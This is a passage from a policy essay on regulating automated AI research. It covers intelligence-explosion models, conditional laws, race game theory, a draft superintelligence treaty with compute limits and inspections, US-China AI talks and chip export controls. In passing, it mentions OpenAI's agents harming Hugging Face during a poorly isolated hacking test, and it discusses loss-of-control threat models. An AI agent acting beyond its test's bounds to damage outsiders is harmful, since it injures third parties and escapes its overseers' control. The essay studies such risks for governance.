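That result requires research to be fully automated first, and it doesn't account for shortages of computing power and data. The estimates are also very uncertain. In two of the three fields, the 90% interval for the ratio λ/β includes values below 1, at which progress would fade. Chan and colleagues add that the data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so the model may attribute to researchers some progress that was due to more chips.

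Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the most extreme kind of growth is harder to reach than such models suggest, because each new generation of AI takes time to build and put to work. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues find that, in their version of the model, any fixed delay before a new system joins the research prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time.

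This bears on Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days. In the model with a delay, the total number of doublings eventually grows by a fixed percentage per waiting period, about 39% with the estimates above. The total then grows nearly fourfold a year with a 90-day wait, and several thousandfold with Anthropic's planned 14-day trial. These figures follow from an equation and are not a forecast, but they suggest that the length of the wait matters a great deal and that even a long wait would only slow the process.

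As far as anyone outside the companies could tell, the process was not self-sustaining in late 2026. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed to sustain it but were probably approaching that level. METR found that people still controlled the research at Anthropic and that AI acted largely as an assistant. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

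The companies were still speeding up. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, and gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for the overall speed-up. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Well-informed people had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

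Anthropic's staff reported that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet the pace of progress had not quite doubled. They may have overestimated the benefit, as people in earlier METR research did, or something other than their own work may have been holding progress back. A regulator would want to know which, because a shortage of computing power, for example, could keep the pace down for years, but a survey error would not. Most of the evidence that might settle this is in the part that Anthropic redacted.

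### Laws that wait for evidence

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures now and activate them as evidence comes in, because progress during such an acceleration would be too fast for normal lawmaking. They recommend that governments first gather information. To do this, governments would consider requiring companies to report how much research AI does and how quickly models improve, and perhaps place independent auditors inside the companies. Chan and colleagues also recommend developing ways to slow or limit automated research, and preparing the rest of society for its possible effects.

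A legislature could reasonably respond to Collingridge's dilemma by passing a law now whose stricter rules take effect only under certain conditions, for example if a company's rate of progress doubles and AI is the likely cause. People who think this will never happen would have less reason to oppose the law. It could also be easier to pass than immediate licensing, though Trump might veto both.

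In the Anthropic case, METR's estimate neither shows that such a condition is met nor rules it out, so the drafters would have to decide whether the company or the regulator bears the burden of proof. Waiting for a clearer signal may not help much, because in the model by Li, Gao and colleagues, the uncertainty about when growth will run away stays the same proportion of the time remaining, even as that point approaches.

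Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could use a badly designed conditional law to slow every company except one it favours. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that risk, provided that companies have to comply while their appeals are heard. The agency would also need its staff in place before the law's condition was met. If AI takes over most research, there will be fewer people with recent experience of doing it themselves, whom a regulator would most want to hire.

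## Agreement between states

A country's law applies only to companies that operate or sell there. A US licensing law could keep a dangerous model off the American market, wherever it was built, but could not stop a Chinese company from building one in China. How much this matters depends on how far ahead American companies are and how much the law slows them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A licence that delayed every release by a month would cut that six-month lead to five. A limit that slowed American development by a third would use up the lead in 18 months.

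A country can enforce some strict rules without agreement from other states. A regulator with the power to stop a poorly isolated hacking test would barely slow its country's companies, and would protect people from those companies, as Hugging Face needed protecting from OpenAI. Rules that hold back development for years are much harder for one country to maintain alone.

### The race as a game

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. Winning the race is worth 10 points and losing is worth nothing. If both hold back, each gets 6 points from the AI it already has. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets 5 points on average. The table gives A's points first.

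| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| A races | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

State A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 10 by racing instead of 6, and if B races, A gets 5 instead of 0. B is in the same position, so both race and get 5, though both would prefer the 6 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back gives little assurance, because each side does better by breaking it.

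Now suppose both governments believe that, whether one state races or both do, the winner has a 10% chance of losing control of its system, in which case each state would lose 100 points. A state that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | −10, −1 |
| A races | −1, −10 | −5.5, −5.5 |

A now does best by holding back if B holds back, but it still does better by racing if B races, because the danger is the same either way and racing gives A a chance of winning. This is an assurance game, in which each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 39% likely to do so. Inspections could give A that confidence, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma A would race even if certain that B was holding back.

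The points are invented, but they show that even a small perceived risk can change the game. With these points, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma once both sides put the risk above about 4%. If A joining the race would raise the risk from 10% to more than 14%, A does better to hold back even while B races.

But both governments have to believe in the danger. If only A does, B is still in the prisoner's dilemma and will race, and A will probably race too because it expects this.

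### Koonin's case against regulating development

In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin (2026) accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI in areas such as hiring, lending and medicine. He thinks the development of more capable systems is different, because dozens of countries take part and none can decide alone what gets built. He expects attempts to restrain development worldwide to fail because of verification problems, self-interest and lost benefits.

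He argues that an AI agreement would be harder to verify than a weapons agreement. Nuclear programmes need large plants and rare materials that inspectors can find. A biological weapons programme can be much smaller, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. He says AI offers no comparable way to check, and concludes that a bedroom could serve as a laboratory. The methods are published, and anyone can copy a model's weights in seconds. From outside, a rented cluster training a model with 70 billion parameters looks the same as one forecasting the weather.

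Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, takes nearly the opposite view in the magazine Persuasion. He points out that only a few companies can make advanced chips and that satellites can find huge data centres.

The two men are partly describing different activities. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which would occupy 1,000 H100 chips at full speed for about ten weeks. Nobody trains a model that size in a bedroom, and the owner of a rented cluster knows who is paying. People can, however, run or adapt a small published model in a bedroom. Koonin is right that a treaty can do little about weights already in circulation, but he underestimates how visible frontier training is. He is also right that satellite images cannot distinguish training from weather forecasting, which is why Scher and colleagues want inspectors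 inside the buildings.

Koonin argues that self-interested states keep agreements while compliance is easy and abandon them when it becomes hard, as many have done with climate targets. AI also brings military power, so states would gain more by cheating. Authoritarian states could ignore the rules in secret while open societies complied publicly, so the treaty would restrain only the countries he worries about least.

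This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it assumes that a more capable system makes its owner stronger. Miotti replies that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building something that could overpower every government. If leaders came to agree with him, a treaty would be in each state's own interest. Koonin's point about secrecy would still matter, because the states would then be in an assurance game, where a state does worst if it holds back while the other races.

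He argues that most countries lost little by giving up nuclear weapons, but giving up better AI means giving up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields. Doctors and farmers would press for these, and he doubts any government could resist for long. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and make exceptions for medical technology and self-driving cars. That should reduce the opposition, though they accept that their plan gives up real benefits.

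Koonin prefers narrow agreements on uses that are very dangerous and bring few benefits. He suggests covering lethal weapons without meaningful human control, AI-assisted design of biological or chemical weapons, and attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. At home, he would require developers to keep records of capabilities, tests and incidents for a government body to inspect. He also wants the United States to stay ahead. He acknowledges that not everyone at Hoover agrees. The historian Niall Ferguson has called for a US–China détente built on AI arms control.

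### A draft treaty and the campaign for a ban

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Miotti wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence development at home and then lead an international agreement. His article does not say at what point a system would become illegal. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already addressed that question, using principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

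The most detailed answer is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work on technical governance at MIRI. It defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that ability, the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The inspector then has to prove only that they exceeded the limits.

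| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Other training above 10^22 operations | Allowed with approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Training below 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |
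| Research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Prohibited |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much with further training.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and a technical body would carry it out. A developer who wanted to train a model between the limits would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the operations needed. On-site inspectors representing both countries would have to approve the training run in writing, and the run could use only methods on an approved list. Each country would have 120 days to declare its clusters and gather them into monitored facilities. Taiwan, which makes most of the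 chips, could take part without signing. It already accepts nuclear inspections that way, under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

A country that discovered an illegal training run on its territory would have to stop it and report it. If it refused, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions. They could eventually disrupt the project, for instance by disabling the chips. Miotti's milder list of responses consists of export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation.

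Such threats might work against a small country, but they are much less credible against the United States or China. Sanctions might not deter either one, and an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. The main deterrent for each would be knowing that the other would start racing again.

The draft gives each country a veto over the technical body's decisions. This is sensible for training permits, since a run that worries either country does not go ahead. But it is a poor way to update the limits, because either country could let the treaty go out of date by doing nothing. The head of the technical body could lower the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries agreed to keep it.

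The council would also have to agree to any challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a suspected secret site. Read literally, this rule would let either country block an inspection of itself, although each could still gather its own intelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. With a council of two, the drafters could let either member order an inspection.

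### What inspectors would have to find

Much of the inspectors' work would be physical, and they could do it without knowing anything about a model. Other parts would require them to judge code, people or the model itself.

| What inspectors look for | How they would check | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Monitor the factories that make processors and memory, and follow each chip to its data centre | Whether the count is right |
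| Existing chips and data centres | Sales records, satellite images, power use, whistleblowers, visits | Whether somebody has hidden any |
| Training runs | Physical access to the chips, and a review of code and data | Whether the chips are training a model, and by which methods |
| Forbidden research | Interviews, intelligence, whistleblowers | What researchers are really working on |
| Models trained between the limits | Evaluations, and copies of the model saved during training | Whether the model is becoming dangerous |

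The third premise is a direct problem only for the last row, which concerns models well below the frontier. The exceptions would be riskier, because the technical body could authorise training above 10^24 operations for activities its head considered safe, and someone would then have to judge a larger model.

Small hidden data centres are the main physical problem, since Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find one with 1,000 chips. At a realistic speed, 1,000 H100 chips would reach 10^24 operations in about 12 days, and 100 would take about four months. Someone could therefore break the limit at a site inspectors might well miss.

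Training a model above the limit would be illegal but not by itself a catastrophe, because many such models already exist and nobody has lost control of the world to one. The limit is set low to leave a margin. To risk a catastrophe, a project would have to go far beyond the limit by using more chips or more time, and either would make discovery more likely.

The history of arms control suggests that inspectors would monitor AI chips more effectively than AI research. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Each side could check the other's compliance without trusting its word or understanding its designs. Inspectors visited bases and watched missiles being blown up or crushed, and each country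 stationed a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

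Inspectors can count chips much as they counted missiles, and can watch a chip factory from its gate. Research on better algorithms is harder to monitor, as biological weapons research is, because a few people can do it in an ordinary building and the same work may have harmless uses. Scher and colleagues hope that monitoring will be manageable because few people are able to do this research, by their estimate thousands or tens of thousands. But the Soviet biological weapons programme employed at least that many people and stayed largely hidden for years, until defectors described it.

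### How long monitoring could last

A treaty that limited only computing power would have to cover smaller amounts of hardware every year. If efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after about two and a half years a single H100 could do what 16 can do today. After about four years, a gaming card with a sixth of an H100's speed could do the same. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the gaming card could do it after about two and a half years.

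Inspectors would then have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable. They want to restrict research so that such monitoring never becomes necessary. If their restrictions cut the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to 1.3-fold, it would take more than ten years before a single H100 could do what takes 16 today. But another discovery as useful as the transformer, which reduced the compute needed about sevenfold by an estimate they cite, would shorten that time by more than seven years.

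Restrictions on research would prevent scientists from pursuing or publishing some ideas, and officials would question them about their work. A government could also use the lists of researchers and chips against its opponents. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty could help an authoritarian government, but they think the present course is more dangerous, because whoever first built a superintelligence they could control might hold unrivalled power. They estimate that this group would number between one and ten people. Their argument is a good reply to people who want no rules, but a weaker one to people who prefer licensing, which would constrain companies without requiring governments to restrict research.

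Even strong supporters of a ban do not expect it to be permanent. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it cannot, because somebody will eventually find a much cheaper method or get round the rules. Holding AI back forever would probably take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". The plan is to gain enough time for biotechnology to produce much more intelligent people, who might then be able to build superintelligence safely. That could easily take decades. Scher and colleagues would also consider lifting the restrictions once researchers had been solving alignment problems successfully for years. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might be too short.

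Koonin doubts that any country could keep such restrictions for long, and the history of arms control partly supports him. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and from the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. If each American presidential term brought a 20% chance of withdrawal, a treaty would have about a one in three chance of surviving 20 years. The INF Treaty still kept the missiles it banned out of Europe for three decades, so a treaty can be worth having even if it eventually fails, though less so for superintelligence if a single breach could be fatal.

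### US–China talks since September 2026

The two governments are discussing much less than a treaty. On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Later that week in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the alert channel and to regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", and the Chinese one uses "AI".

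On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US-China talks to cover testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A president who thinks mainly about the lead is in a prisoner's dilemma, where each country has reason to refuse limits even though both would be better off accepting them.

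Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's account was more general and mentioned no specific military promise. Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). If Bessent is right, this is close to the kind of narrow agreement Koonin recommends, but it would be hard to verify. An inspector who examined a drone could not tell whether its software would wait for a human in wartime.

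The alert channel is also unfinished. As of 17 November, officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that both countries would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. OpenAI took about a week to learn what its agents had done to Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, the US government could not have warned China before then, and without a reporting law it might have learned of the incident even later.

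Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official also quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. The channel could still be a first step towards a treaty, since the staged plan that Scher and colleagues propose begins with transparency and building confidence. So far, neither government has agreed to limit what its companies may develop. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

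### Export controls and chip smuggling

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips. It already banned sales of the best ones to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced American chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to computing power above a set limit. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, though many American companies are exempt. Data centres must find out who owns or controls their customers.

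At full speed, 750 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule should make it much harder for a Chinese company to train a frontier model on rented American chips at one site. But the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, and a company might rent smaller amounts from several unconnected sites.

The rule may also face a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to advise that export law did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to bring it under that law.

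Investigators already find it hard to track chips. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and American agents and Singapore police checked the company's sites in June 2025. The criminal inquiry was still open in November 2026. The draft treaty would give countries 120 days to locate every cluster larger than 16 H100s. That deadline looks very optimistic, even though inspectors would have more cooperation than the Megaspeed investigators did.

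Export controls and a treaty have opposite effects on trust, though they need some of the same tools, including records of who owns each chip and checks on data centre customers. The controls are meant to keep the United States ahead, and a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that a treaty limiting computing power had the same purpose. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures against the new rule, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

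The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. The most advanced chip it is allowed to buy is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them while they try to develop alternatives, though he thinks they are many years behind. Miotti's plan relies on a supply chain that the United States and its allies control. If China makes more of its own chips, the allies will learn less from their own factories, and any treaty will depend more on China letting foreign inspectors into its factories.
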